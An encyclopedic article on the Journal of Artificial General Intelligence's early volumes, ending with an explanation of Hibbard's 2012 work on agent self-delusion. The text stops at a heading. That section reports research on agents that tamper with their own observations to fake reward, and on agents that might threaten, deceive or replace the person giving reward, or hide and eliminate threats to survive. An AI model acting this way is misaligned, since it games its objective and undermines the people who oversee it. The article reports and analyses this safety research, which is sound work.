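# The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, 2009 to 2015

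## Why was the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence founded, and where else could its authors publish?

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* (JAGI) is a small academic journal, free to read online, whose first issue came out in December 2009. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of problems, as a human mind can, rather than one kind of task. Its editor is Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia. Most of the pages in its first six volumes, from 2009 to 2015, were about designs for general-purpose systems and ways of measuring intelligence. A few papers were about the dangers of such systems, when they were likely to arrive, and their legal status.

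### The complaint against narrow AI

The researchers behind the journal believed that their field had abandoned its original goal. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that AI began with the goal of building a "thinking machine", but that several ambitious projects failed and mainstream researchers moved to single-domain problems and single-purpose programs during the 1970s and 1980s. In Wang's view, this left a collection of loosely related subfields with no common foundation. The publisher's summary of *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* (2008), the proceedings of the first AGI conference, gives a milder account, in which the original task "proved more difficult than expected" and researchers drifted towards narrower ones. Ben Goertzel (2007), a mathematician and AI entrepreneur who organised much of the movement, also attributed the neglect to difficulty, arguing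 that a system that reflects on itself and learns creatively is harder to build than a narrow program and harder to treat mathematically than an idealised, totally general one.

That history comes from people promoting a cause, but at least one sympathetic outsider described the field similarly. The Oxford philosopher Vincent Müller wrote in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014) that nearly all AI work at the time concerned specialised technology far removed from any general ability.

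To many in the movement, "AGI" meant what "AI" had originally meant, and the added letter distinguished it from work on specific problems. The word "general" was easy to misread, so Wang and Goertzel explained in 2007 that they meant a machine with the potential to solve any problem, "given proper experience", rather than one that can solve every problem. In 2012, Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* defined AGI as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, including the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas.

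### From Bethesda to the first issue

Wang and Goertzel had worked together at Webmind, a New York company at first called Intelligenesis. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* shows that Wang was there from 1998 to 2001 and rose to director of research. Goertzel was the chief technology officer. In 2001 Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, started compiling a book titled *Artificial General Intelligence*. It came out in 2006, and by Wang's account the research field began with it.

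The same year, Goertzel chaired a workshop of about 40 researchers in Bethesda, Maryland. They agreed that intelligence should be studied as a whole, but not on what AGI was or how to reach it. In the opening chapter of the workshop's proceedings, Wang and Goertzel answered eight common objections, including that AGI is impossible, that it is hype and that work on it is premature. The last was that AGI is dangerous, so safety came up from the beginning, though as an objection to be answered.

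A call for papers for a full conference followed in April 2007. Williams (2007), in *CFP*, circulated it to researchers in knowledge representation, and it opened with the familiar account of a field that had settled for narrow domains. The conference, AGI-08, took place at the University of Memphis in March 2008. It kept a tie to mainstream AI, since a later call from Klein (2007), in *CFP*, said it would be held "in cooperation with AAAI", the field's main professional association. In a notice reproduced on the ILLC's *News and Events* page, the organisers of the second conference still described theirs as the only major series devoted wholly to AI at the human level and beyond.

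The page limits in that notice also suggest a practical reason why a journal might be useful, although the organisers did not present them as one. AGI-09 accepted full papers of six pages and position statements of two. Six pages is very little for a theory of mind or a mathematical framework. The journal had no such limit in practice. Goertzel's survey of the whole field, published there in December 2014, ran to 48 pages, according to dblp's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 5*.

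JAGI began taking submissions on 30 September 2008. Suber (2008), who kept a running record of open-access publishing, noted two unusual features: authors paid no fee, and they could choose between traditional peer review and open review. The 61-page first issue appeared more than fourteen months after submissions opened. According to dblp's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 1*, it contained an editorial and three papers, one of them Wang's own.

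### What the journal was for

Wang (2009) wrote the two-page editorial *What Makes JAGI Special*. The AGI Society's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* page has a fuller statement of the journal's aims and scope. The statement starts from the premise that building a general-purpose system poses very different problems from building a special-purpose one. The journal therefore emphasizes the long-term potential of research towards AGI rather than immediate applications.

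Authors may therefore write about a detail of a system only if they clearly show how it relates to intelligence as a whole, by addressing the "generality, extensibility, and scalability" of the technique. In a conventional AI journal, speed on a standard set of problems might be enough to justify a paper on a faster planning program. In JAGI, the program's designer would also have to explain whether the method carried over to other domains, could take on new functions, and would keep working as the system grew.

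Beyond that condition the editors welcomed nearly everything. The aims list symbolic, connectionist (neural network), statistical, evolutionary, robotic and information-theoretic work, as well as combinations of them. The conference organisers had been just as open in 2007, when they invited approaches that they had "never heard of". With so little agreement on the target, a stricter policy would have been hard to defend. Wang distinguishes five things that AGI projects try to reproduce:

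- the structure of the brain;
- human behaviour, as in the Turing test;
- the capability to solve hard practical problems;
- a set of cognitive functions, which is the usual aim of a cognitive architecture (a general design for a mind, setting out how memory, perception, learning and action fit together);
- a general principle of rationality, as in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal general agent, which no real computer can run.

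Wang argues that the best route to one of these is usually a poor route to the others. A journal that backed only one would have lost most of its contributors.

Neither safety nor ethics appears in the aims, and Wang's own opinions may help explain why. Wang writes that AGI researchers know their responsibility, but that most of them think, on present evidence, that progress will benefit humanity. Wang also considers the open problems of safety a reason to speed up the research. Critics of AGI would dispute this, because faster progress also leaves less time to solve those problems. Still, the aims did not exclude safety papers, and an emphasis on long-term potential can easily cover long-term harm.

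### Owners, editors and publishers

The Artificial General Intelligence Society, a non-profit organisation registered in Delaware, owns JAGI today, but it did not exist when the journal was founded. The Society's *Governance* (2023) page dates its first board to September 2011, shortly after the Society was formed and almost two years after the journal's first issue. A description on the directory Chatbots.org, *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seems to preserve the earlier arrangement. It lists almost the same aims as the journal's present page, but names no owner and describes the journal as "supported by" the AGI research community. The first editorial has an online publication date of 23 November 2011, two months after the board took office, which suggests that the early issues moved to a new platform around then.

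The Society now publishes the journal itself, with a firm called Paradigm Publishing Services as its partner.

Goertzel led the Society, which came to own JAGI, and wrote for the journal but did not edit it. Goertzel claims in a curriculum vitae (Goertzel, 2021) to have founded and steered the conference series, and the Society lists Goertzel as its chair and as head of the conference steering committee. Wang is the journal's editor and the Society's vice chair. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of AGI, also introduced Wang in an interview as the journal's chief executive editor.

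### Other places for work on risk

Someone with a paper on the dangers of advanced AI could publish in several places besides JAGI, and the nearest was the AGI conference. The contents page of AGI-08 (2008) lists nine workshop papers, including Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", Hugo de Garis's "The Artilect War", and a paper by Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj on stages of ethical development in AGI systems. Ronald Arkin's design for building ethical limits into lethal robots was in the main programme. The conference had therefore published on ethics before JAGI published anything. Several papers in 2011 examined how an agent might go wrong in pursuing its goals, and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who also wrote for JAGI's first issue, returned to such failures at the 2012 meeting.

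Even the journal's editor, Wang, published a safety paper in the conference proceedings, the four-page "Safe baby AGI" (2015), written with Jordi Bieger and Kristinn Thórisson. Conferences publish faster than journals and accept preliminary ideas more readily, which helped in a subject with few settled results.

Papers on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, could also appear in journals such as *Minds and Machines*, *Ethics and Information Technology*, *AI & Society* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. These journals had more standing than JAGI and reached philosophers as well as engineers, but their papers on the subject often dealt more with ethical rules for particular machines than with the behaviour of a system more capable than its makers.

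The largest single collection on that second question appeared in a rival AI journal. In December 2012 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a conference on the impacts and risks of AGI, jointly with that year's AGI conference. Müller, who organised its academic side with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, thanked the AGI community for starting the connection. Most of the roughly 150 people at the main meeting also attended the risk sessions. The organisers accepted 11 of 39 submissions (28 per cent) after double-blind review. JAGI today gives its rejection rate only as "more than 30 per cent", so its acceptance rate could be anything below 70 per cent.

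Nine papers from the Oxford meeting went into a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in 2014. They covered more of the subject than JAGI had managed in five years:

- Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing agent could turn harmful if it began to acquire resources for its goal, and called for formal proofs of safety.
- Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous predictions about AI and found them poor, above all the optimistic ones.
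- Miles Brundage traced the limits of machine ethics to the nature of ethics itself.
- Roman Yampolskiy asked how to stop an agent from satisfying its utility function (the rule that gives each possible course of events a number for the agent to maximise) by some useless shortcut.
- Anders Sandberg considered whether a brain emulation, a working software copy of a scanned brain, could suffer or have rights.

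The other four papers dealt with the path to general AI and ways to give such a system good values. One, by Goertzel, described an architecture meant to keep its original benevolent goals while improving itself. Goertzel, who chaired the society that owned JAGI, had published a main safety proposal in another organization's journal, although the conference determined where it appeared.

Müller warned in his editorial that work on the risks of general AI was in danger of looking "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy", since nobody knew what form a general AI would take. He argued that high stakes justify research even at low odds, just as a 3 per cent chance of a crash would be reason enough to leave a plane. This is a good argument for studying the risk, but it does not settle whether anyone could yet study it rigorously, and a journal editor who doubted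 this had grounds to reject such papers.

### Whether to write for journals at all

Some of the people most worried about AGI were unsure whether publishing in journals was worth the effort. Supporters of the Singularity Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on "Friendly AI" (advanced AI designed to be reliably good for humanity), discussed the question in 2011. The argument for publishing was that the Institute had no papers in established peer-reviewed journals, so academics had little reason to read its ideas and donors had some reason to doubt them. Publication would also bring criticism, some of it useful. But the Institute's writers would have to adopt the vocabulary of existing fields and cite earlier work.

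A list of suitable venues from that discussion placed JAGI under AGI rather than machine ethics. On this view, its papers met the usual academic standards of style and citation, but the journal was brand new, had little prestige and was less picky than older journals. This description was fair, since JAGI had published only one thin volume and part of a second.

The opposing case, made at length in 2012, was that papers are a bad medium for discussing Friendly AI because they take months or years to appear, most people outside universities cannot access them, hardly anyone reads them, and referees reward conformity. The Oxford special issue supports part of this. Its papers came from a meeting in December 2012 and went online in April and May 2014. By June 2015, according to the contents page of the Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence's *Special Issue* (2014), Omohundro's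 article had 17,559 views on the publisher's site, but the median for the nine papers was 194, and Goertzel's had 52. These counts leave out views of copies on the authors' own websites, so they understate the readership, perhaps by a lot.

The Institute conceded that its researchers did nearly all their thinking about Friendly AI in conversation and on mailing lists, and it did not expect papers to change that. It argued that papers were still useful because writing them forced researchers to be clear and to connect each claim to earlier research, and because they reached busy academics who used peer review to decide what to read. The Institute could also post free copies long before the journal version appeared. It maintained that papers by Bostrom and Yudkowsky had drawn several important people into the field, though it named only two of them.

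Some of the complaints did not apply to JAGI. It charged neither authors nor readers, so nobody had to choose between paying a fee and putting a paper behind a paywall. It also reached one of the two audiences that some at the Institute cared about most, the general public and competent AGI researchers. But it could do little for an author who needed prestige, and it published too few issues to solve the problem of delay.

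### The journal since 2015

The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence (JAGI) has stayed small. Its list of volumes shows one a year from volume 6 in 2015 to volume 14 in 2023. Its best-known contributors appeared together in a 2020 special issue of commentaries on Wang's definition of artificial intelligence, with a reply from Wang. The AGI Society's *Volume 11 (2020)* (2020) page lists Richard Sutton, François Chollet, Shane Legg, Yampolskiy and others. No volume is dated 2024. The first issue of volume 15 appeared in November 2025, according to the AGI Society's *Volume 15 (2025)* (2025) page.

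## What did the journal publish from 2009 to 2015?

The first six volumes of JAGI contain eleven issues and 42 items. No issue is dated 2011. Most of the themes and guest editors in this table come from the publisher's list of issues, on the journal's page *Volume 3 (2012): Issue 1 (May 2012)* (2012).

| Issue | Theme | Guest editors | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(1), December 2009 | None | None | 4 |
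| 2(1), June 2010 | None | None | 1 |
| 2(2), December 2010 | Cognitive architectures and model comparison | Lebiere, Gonzalez, Warwick | 7 |
| 3(1), May 2012 | None | None | 2 |
| 3(2), June 2012 | Cognitive architectures and autonomy | Duch, Tan, Franklin (commentaries only) | 2 |
| 3(3), December 2012 | Self-programming | Thórisson, Nivel, Sanz | 5 |
| 4(1), November 2013 | None | None | 2 |
| 4(2), December 2013 | Conceptual commitments of AGI systems | Dindo, Marshall, Pezzulo | 2 |
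| 4(3), December 2013 | Brain emulation | Koene, Deca | 8 |
| 5(1), December 2014 | None | None | 2 |
| 6(1), December 2015 | Computational creativity | Besold, Kühnberger, Veale | 7 |

The journal published 35 articles, five editorials and two sets of commentaries from 2009 to 2015, for a total of 42 items if each set counts as one. The bibliography dblp lists only 40 because its pages *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 3* (2012) and *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 4* (2013) each omit a set of commentaries.

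Five of the 42 items are mainly about safety, ethics, law or forecasting. One is Hibbard's 2012 paper on agents that deceive themselves, and the other four appeared together in the brain emulation issue. The five items fill 89 of the 964 pages, or about 9 per cent. A looser count would add Goertzel's 2014 survey, whose subtitle includes "Future Prospects".

Some papers became available to readers later than the date on their issue. The journal's page for *Volume 4 (2013): Issue 3 (December 2013)* (2013) shows that all eight items went online in April 2014, as did the rest of that volume. The commentaries in the June 2012 issue were not accepted until October. The difference matters when working out who published an idea first, and it explains why references can give two different years for the same paper.

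### The first issue

Hutter was already known for AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009), he proposed what he called a scaled-down, practical version. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes, acts and receives rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Efficient algorithms exist for small Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Real problems rarely come in that form. A robot with a camera, for example, receives a stream of images, and a human designer usually has to decide which features matter. Hutter wanted to automate that decision.

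The method uses a function, Φ (phi), that turns the agent's whole history into a single state. In chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the current board is enough. For moving objects in classical physics, their positions at two successive moments are enough, since together they give the velocity. In a clinical trial, a tally of outcomes is enough. The entire history would also be enough, but no state would ever recur, so the agent could learn nothing from one occasion about the next.

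To choose between candidate functions, Hutter asks how briefly the agent could write down its past using each one. For a sequence of n symbols of m kinds, the length in bits is roughly

n·H + ½(m − 1)·log₂ n

where H is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each symbol is. The first term is the cost of the data once the frequencies are known, and the second is the cost of stating the frequencies. By this formula, 100 coin tosses with 50 heads take about 103 bits, while 100 tosses with 90 heads take only about 50.

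Hutter adapts the formula to the states and rewards that each function produces, and prefers the function with the shortest total code length. If a function puts every history into one state, the states take no space to record, but the rewards may look random. If it divides histories into too many states, the agent has to record a separate set of frequencies for each one. A good function is somewhere in between. Hutter also gives a second version that measures only the code for the rewards, since the first probably penalises large sets of states too heavily.

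An agent that acted only on its estimates would still behave badly. If treatment A cured the first patient and treatment B killed the second, the agent would keep choosing A and never find out whether B's result was just bad luck. To fix this, Hutter borrows a method from earlier algorithms and adds an imaginary state with a very high reward. The agent believes it is most likely to reach this state through actions it has rarely tried.

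The result is a complete algorithm, but Hutter wrote that unstructured MDPs are suited only to very simple tasks. He left open how to search for good functions and whether the criterion was the right one. A second part, for structured problems, was "in progress" in 2009. It appeared in the same journal in June 2021, according to the journal's home page.

Wang's own paper in the issue, *Formalization of Evidence* (2009), compares three ways a reasoning system could record the support for a belief. A binary value, true or false, cannot properly handle inconclusive evidence. A single number, such as a probability, can express a degree of belief but lacks the information needed to revise it. Wang therefore argues that a system open to new evidence needs at least two numbers for each belief.

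Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) works this way, and Temple University's course notes, *NARS as an AGI*, explain it with ravens. Each black raven is evidence for "ravens are black", and each raven of another colour is evidence against it. The first number, frequency, is the share of the evidence that is positive. The second, confidence, is w/(w + k), where w is the amount of evidence so far and k is a constant that sets how much future evidence to consider. With k set to 1, one black raven gives a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. A hundred give the same frequency but a confidence of 0.99. A white raven should therefore change a belief based on one raven far more than a belief based on a hundred.

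This is a good argument against storing only a probability, but a weaker one against probability theory as a whole. One of the coding methods in Hutter's paper estimates probabilities from running counts, which also show how much evidence there is, so a Bayesian who keeps the counts has the second number too.

### Formal measures of intelligence

The third paper in the first issue questioned a measure of intelligence that Hutter had helped to devise. Shane Legg and Hutter had defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable environments, weighted towards simpler ones. An environment's weight is 2 to the power −K, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes it, so each extra bit halves the weight. That length depends on which universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) runs the program. Legg and Hutter thought one could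 simply pick a machine, though they cautioned that the choice could affect how agents compare.

*Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) shows that the measure can be biased unless the choice of machine is constrained. A longer draft, *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008), gives the proof. For any environment, one can build a machine on which the one-digit program "1" computes it, which gives that environment a weight of one half. If every other working program on the machine begins with a long enough string of zeros, the weight of all other environments becomes as small as desired. An agent's measured intelligence is then almost exactly half its score in the favoured environment. With the right choice of environment, even AIXI, which has the highest possible score on the original measure, could score lower than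 an agent built to beat it.

Hibbard then tried a version of the measure with a finite number of environments, weighting those with the same number of states equally. But if no environment ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. This is because for every environment that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state, there is another that is identical except that it gives 0. Across the whole set, the past gives no information about the future, so learning doesn't help.

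A useful measure must therefore favour environments where the past helps predict the future, without letting one environment dominate. In his draft, Hibbard suggests writing the environments as short programs in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, since numbers describe much of the physical world. That seems sensible, but it makes the measure depend on human judgement about which worlds are realistic. Hibbard accepts this, and writes that our definition of intelligence ultimately rests on intuitions we develop in the physical world.

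*A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* (Gavane, 2014) dealt with a different weakness in Legg and Hutter's framework. In that framework the agent and environment take turns, so an agent can think for as long as it likes without penalty. Gavane's measure penalizes slow thinking by letting the environment change at any step of the agent's computation. This is closer to ordinary life, where a perfect answer may be useless if it comes too late. Gavane proved that some agents come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score, and that an agent's intelligence on this measure depends on its capacity for parallel processing.

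### The water-tank challenge

These measures all average over huge sets of imaginary environments. The December 2010 special issue took a more practical approach, comparing computer models with people on a single task. Its guest editors had run a competition in 2009, partly funded by the US Army Research Laboratory. In their call for entries, *Predicting Cognitive Performance in Open-ended Dynamic Tasks*, Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick (2009) asked for models that would predict how people behave, including their mistakes, rather than do the task perfectly.

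In the task, Dynamic Stocks and Flows, the player tries to keep a simulated water tank at a target level. In each of 100 rounds, water flows in from a source the player cannot control, and the player then chooses how much to add or remove. People are surprisingly bad at this sort of problem. In an earlier experiment, fewer than half of the graduate students tested at an elite university could correctly sketch how a stock would change, given graphs of its inflow and outflow.

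*Cognitive Architectures, Model Comparison and AGI* (Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick, 2010) describes how entrants built their models using data from people who had played with a steadily rising or falling inflow. Meanwhile, the organisers tested 120 new participants under five conditions that the entrants did not know about. In three conditions, the inflow followed a repeating pattern, such as 1, 5, 1, 5, with random noise added in one case. In the other two, the inflow rose steadily, but the player's decisions took effect after a delay of two or three rounds.

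The competition received nine models. The organisers scored each model on how well it predicted the gap between people's actual and target water levels, using both the size of its error and its correlation with the human data. They ranked the models on both measures in each of the five conditions, then added the ten rankings together. David Reitter's model came first, followed by a model from Iglesias and colleagues and one from Marc Halbrügge.

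The published scores give little reason to trust that order. Correlation scores of this kind run from 0 to 1, and no model scored as high as 0.05 in any condition. With a delay of two rounds, the four most accurate models had errors of about 25,560 gallons, which differed by only about one gallon. Another model in that condition had an error of more than 10³⁷ gallons and still ranked first on correlation. The human data were part of the problem, because a couple of participants also lost control of the tank and missed the target by around 40 million gallons.

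Lebiere and colleagues recognised the problem and tried a second analysis, using the condition with a noisy pattern, that separated correcting the current water level from anticipating the next inflow. Most people corrected the level well, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.85, but anticipated the inflow poorly, with correlations between 0 and 0.4. Reitter's model was better than people at correcting the level, at over 0.9, but its predictions were systematically wrong because they were always one step behind the alternating inflow. The Iglesias model was closest to the average person, but unlike a group of people, it behaved identically on every run. Halbrügge's model was the most human in how much it varied and how it improved with practice. Each of the three could therefore be called the best on some reasonable measure.

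The editors drew three lessons for AGI:

- Researchers from different fields find it hard to explain to each other what a model does, even when they use the same words.
- Standard measures of fit work for simple laboratory tasks but break down on complex, changing ones, which are the tasks that matter most for general intelligence.
- Tests should require models to cope with new conditions, because a solution to one specific task is unlikely to bring fundamental progress.

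The last lesson is the best supported, because every entrant had data on human play and several models still failed badly when the conditions changed. But the new conditions used the same water tank, so the challenge tested a narrow kind of generality.

Other papers in the issue addressed measurement. Terrence Stewart and Robert West proposed a way to test whether a model's performance is equivalent to a person's. Kevin Gluck and colleagues, including Reitter and Halbrügge, examined how to tell whether part of a model contributes to the model's performance.

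### Articles with replies

JAGI twice published a long article with short responses from other researchers and a reply from the authors. This format suited a field with no agreed theory, because researchers with different approaches responded to the same text.

The first article, in 2012, was a 30-page review by Kristinn Thórisson and Helgi Helgasson that compared cognitive architectures by how autonomous they were. *Cognitive architectures and autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012) contains 33 pages of responses to the review, from nine sets of commentators, and the reply. In the opening response, Cristiano Castelfranchi calls the review "very useful and promising".

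The commentators proposed different requirements for autonomy. Włodzisław Duch's title states that it requires creativity and meta-learning, or learning how to learn, while Frank van der Velde's bases it on the development of cognition. Antonio Chella asked whether agents without bodies are really autonomous. Wang, who also contributed a commentary, had already taken a less strict view of bodies. A 2009 conference paper listed in *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* asks whether a laptop has a body, and holds that being embodied means taking experience into account. By that test, a program without a robot could qualify as embodied. If Chella's doubt is justified, a designer needs a robot, or at least a simulated one, before claiming to have built an autonomous agent.

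The second debate, dated December 2013, was about LIDA (the Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent), a cognitive architecture developed by Stan Franklin and colleagues. Franklin, Strain and colleagues (2014) set out LIDA's "conceptual commitments", the tentative hypotheses that connect separate mental functions into one theory. They wanted AGI researchers to discuss which commitments are essential, or at least useful, for building general agents.

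*Conceptual Commitments of AGI Systems* (Dindo, Marshall and Pezzulo, 2014) contains six responses and a reply. Benjamin Angerer and Stefan Schneider argued that LIDA had a further commitment. Olivier Georgeon and David Aha proposed one of their own, "radical interactionism", and John Laird described the commitments of a rival architecture, Soar. The question of bodies came up again when Travis Wiltshire and colleagues asked whether LIDA agents could be socially interactive without them. An exchange like this can expose hidden assumptions, but researchers would need tests to find out which architecture works better, and the water-tank challenge had shown how difficult such tests were.

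### Self-programming, surveys and creativity

The December 2012 issue was about self-programming, in which a system writes or changes its own code instead of relying on people to program each new ability. The guest editors linked this to "constructivist" methods, which leave the system to build much of its own structure. Wojciech Skaba described AGINAO, an engine for self-programming. Wang took a different approach in "Solving a Problem With or Without a Program", asking whether a system always needs a program to solve a problem. He had previously argued for solving problems case by case, using whatever knowledge and resources are available at the time, which would let a system deal with a new problem without first writing a general procedure for it.

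Self-programming is relevant to safety because a system that can rewrite itself might also change its goals. None of the five titles in the issue mentions this connection.

Goertzel's main contribution to JAGI was his December 2014 survey, "Artificial General Intelligence: Concept, State of the Art, and Future Prospects", the longest item in the six volumes. The only other paper in the issue, by Daqi Dong and Franklin, was also a review, and compared how different cognitive architectures carry out actions.

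The last issue of the period, in December 2015, was about computational creativity. According to dblp's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 6* (2015), its six articles included two on how a machine might invent new concepts. One started from image schemas (basic patterns drawn from bodily experience, such as containment or movement along a path), and the other from statistics on word use. Hugo Gonçalo Oliveira presented a program that writes song lyrics on a chosen subject, and Thomas Manzini and colleagues worked on word puzzles. The remaining papers were about mathematical proof and how people see human intelligence in things made by machines.

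## How did Bill Hibbard propose to stop an AI agent from deceiving itself?

JAGI published its first paper mainly about safety, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012), in May 2012. Hibbard tried to solve the problem of self-delusion, in which an agent tampers with its own observations so that its goal appears to be met. Researchers had argued in two papers at the 2011 AGI conference that capable agents would do this or something similar.

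Self-delusion is also called wireheading, a term that comes from experiments on rats. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) describes how James Olds and Peter Milner put wires into rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that sent current through the wires. In later experiments, rats chose to stimulate their brains' reward centres rather than eat, to the point of starvation.

### The delusion box

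The 2011 papers and Hibbard's reply all use the same kind of idealised agent. Its utility function applies to its history, which is all its actions and observations so far, and it takes the action with the highest expected total future utility. AIXI, one such agent, treats every program that could have produced its observations as a possible world and gives shorter programs more weight. Its utility comes from a reward included in each observation.

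In the real world, an agent would probably have a good deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including its own sensors. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau represent this control as a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. With every action, the agent does something to the world and also gives the box a program. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace them with anything it likes.

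An agent that seeks reward can set the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects from acting honestly in a world that has one. The two options then have these values per step:

- using the box: at least P × 1
- acting honestly: at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The second line assumes that honest behaviour earns the full reward if there is no box. Under that assumption, the agent prefers the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is about 0.71 if honest action earns 0.6 on average, and about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. An agent that does well honestly therefore needs to be more confident that the box exists, but it can gain confidence by exploring, and the threshold stays below 1 unless honest action earns the full reward. Because the bounds favour honesty, the agent might also switch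 before P reaches the threshold.

Ring and Orseau made similar arguments about two other agents. One that seeks a goal would fake the observations that count as reaching it, and one that seeks to predict its observations would feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use the box, because it gains most from observations it did not expect. Hibbard considered that agent too specialised to be a general solution. He also pointed out that the arguments hold however the agent forms its beliefs, so a better way of learning would not help unless the utility function also changed.

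A self-deluded agent could still be dangerous. A reward-seeking agent only has to fake its reward, so it can still reason and receive other information about the world. When Ring and Orseau also let the environment alter the agent's program, they argued that such an agent could come to behave exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. A goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use its delusion box, or make one by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

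The other paper from 2011, Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, argues that a reinforcement learner's goals will often conflict with people's because it tries to maximise expected reward, which is not what people want. Anja Heinisch, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute who later discussed Hibbard's paper, gives the example of an agent that receives a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. A clever enough agent could threaten Bob, deceive him or get someone else to replace him. Unlike in the delusion box, the agent's observations are accurate, since someone really did push the button.

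### Utility from a learned model

Hibbard based his solution on his own motives. He wrote that his dogs were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs in his mental model of the world, not about what he could see, so a comforting illusion would not have satisfied him. He could also watch a film without changing his beliefs about the real world, because he knew it was make-believe.

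An agent could do the same in two steps. It first learns a model of its environment, by looking for the program q with the highest value of

P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the agent's history h, and |q| is the length of q. A good model therefore explains the history well and is short. For example, suppose that a program produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and that the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. The program gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives it 0.125, so the coin would win if its program were just one bit shorter. With a longer history, the evidence would count for more.

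The agent then computes its utility from the model's internal states:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of those states. P(z | h, q) is the probability of that history, given everything the agent has done and observed, and u_q(h, z) is its utility. The formula averages the utilities of all possible histories, weighting each by its probability.

One of Hibbard's examples is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If the evidence makes it 90 per cent likely that Smith is healthy, the agent's utility is 0.9. Suppose the agent then makes its camera show a picture of a healthy Smith. Its history includes the tampering, so its model predicts that the picture no longer depends on Smith. The picture is therefore not evidence about his health, and the utility stays at 0.9. This is why Hibbard's utility function has to use the agent's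 actions as well as its observations. The reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents in the delusion-box arguments computed their utility from observations alone.

With this method, the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned the model, and so can't know which part of the model will represent John Smith. Hibbard proposed giving the agent a specification of Smith, such as his name and address, a physical description, photographs and recordings, and having it search the learned model for a match. The agent would also need to find whatever represents Smith's health. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps exploring.

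Specifications require the designer to know something about the environment. In chess, the designer knows everything and can program the whole model in advance. In a completely unknown environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. Hibbard places the physical world between these extremes, since people know it contains humans, businesses and crops even if they can't write down a full model of it.

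At first, the agent has no model to apply the specification to, so Hibbard gives it a temporary utility function that rewards learning, and switches to the real one when the model is good enough. The agent could decide when to switch by checking how well it predicts its observations.

### Two small worlds

Hibbard tested the idea on paper, in two worlds made of variables that are either true or false. The simpler one, his second example, has a variable s that keeps its value for four steps and is then reset at random to true or false. The agent normally observes s directly, but it can replace the observation with any value, which is its delusion box. It earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value of s, and 0 otherwise.

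The agent can learn that s is separate from what it observes. If it overrides the observation for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back, so something outside the agent must have stored it.

If the agent leaves its observations unaltered, it can predict s with certainty on three steps out of four. On the fourth it has to guess, and is right half the time, so its average utility is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875. If it overrides its observations permanently, it loses track of s and is right only half the time, for an average of 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. The agent would have used the box if Hibbard had defined utility by the observation instead of s, because it could have made every observation match its prediction and scored 1 on every step.

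The first example is harder because the utility depends on a variable that the agent never observes. The agent sees only two of the world's three variables. These two usually repeat a cycle of seven steps, but two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to keep track of seven steps, so the agent can infer that a third variable exists. The agent's utility specification refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", which matches this third variable, and the agent earns 1 for setting one of its actions equal to the variable's value. To check that the agent would find the right rules, Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values. Only the true rules fitted the observations.

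On each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one variable flips and disrupts the cycle. An agent that stops looking will miss these flips, and its estimates will get worse until they are no better than chance. In his 2015 book, Hibbard puts the agent's accuracy at 0.99 if it keeps looking and 0.5 if it doesn't. The first figure seems slightly too low, because under the example's rules the hidden variable copies a value the agent saw one step earlier.

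Hibbard concluded that agents with model-based utility functions avoid self-delusion because they need accurate estimates of the world to maximise utility. This explanation fits his two examples, in which the agent gains utility by estimating something correctly, better than it fits the case of John Smith. Knowing more about Smith's health does not make him healthier, so an agent that cares about him has a reason to keep observing him only if the information helps it choose what to do, such as which treatment to give. Neither example includes such a choice, because the agent's actions never affect the variables it cares about.

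### Would the agent change its own goal?

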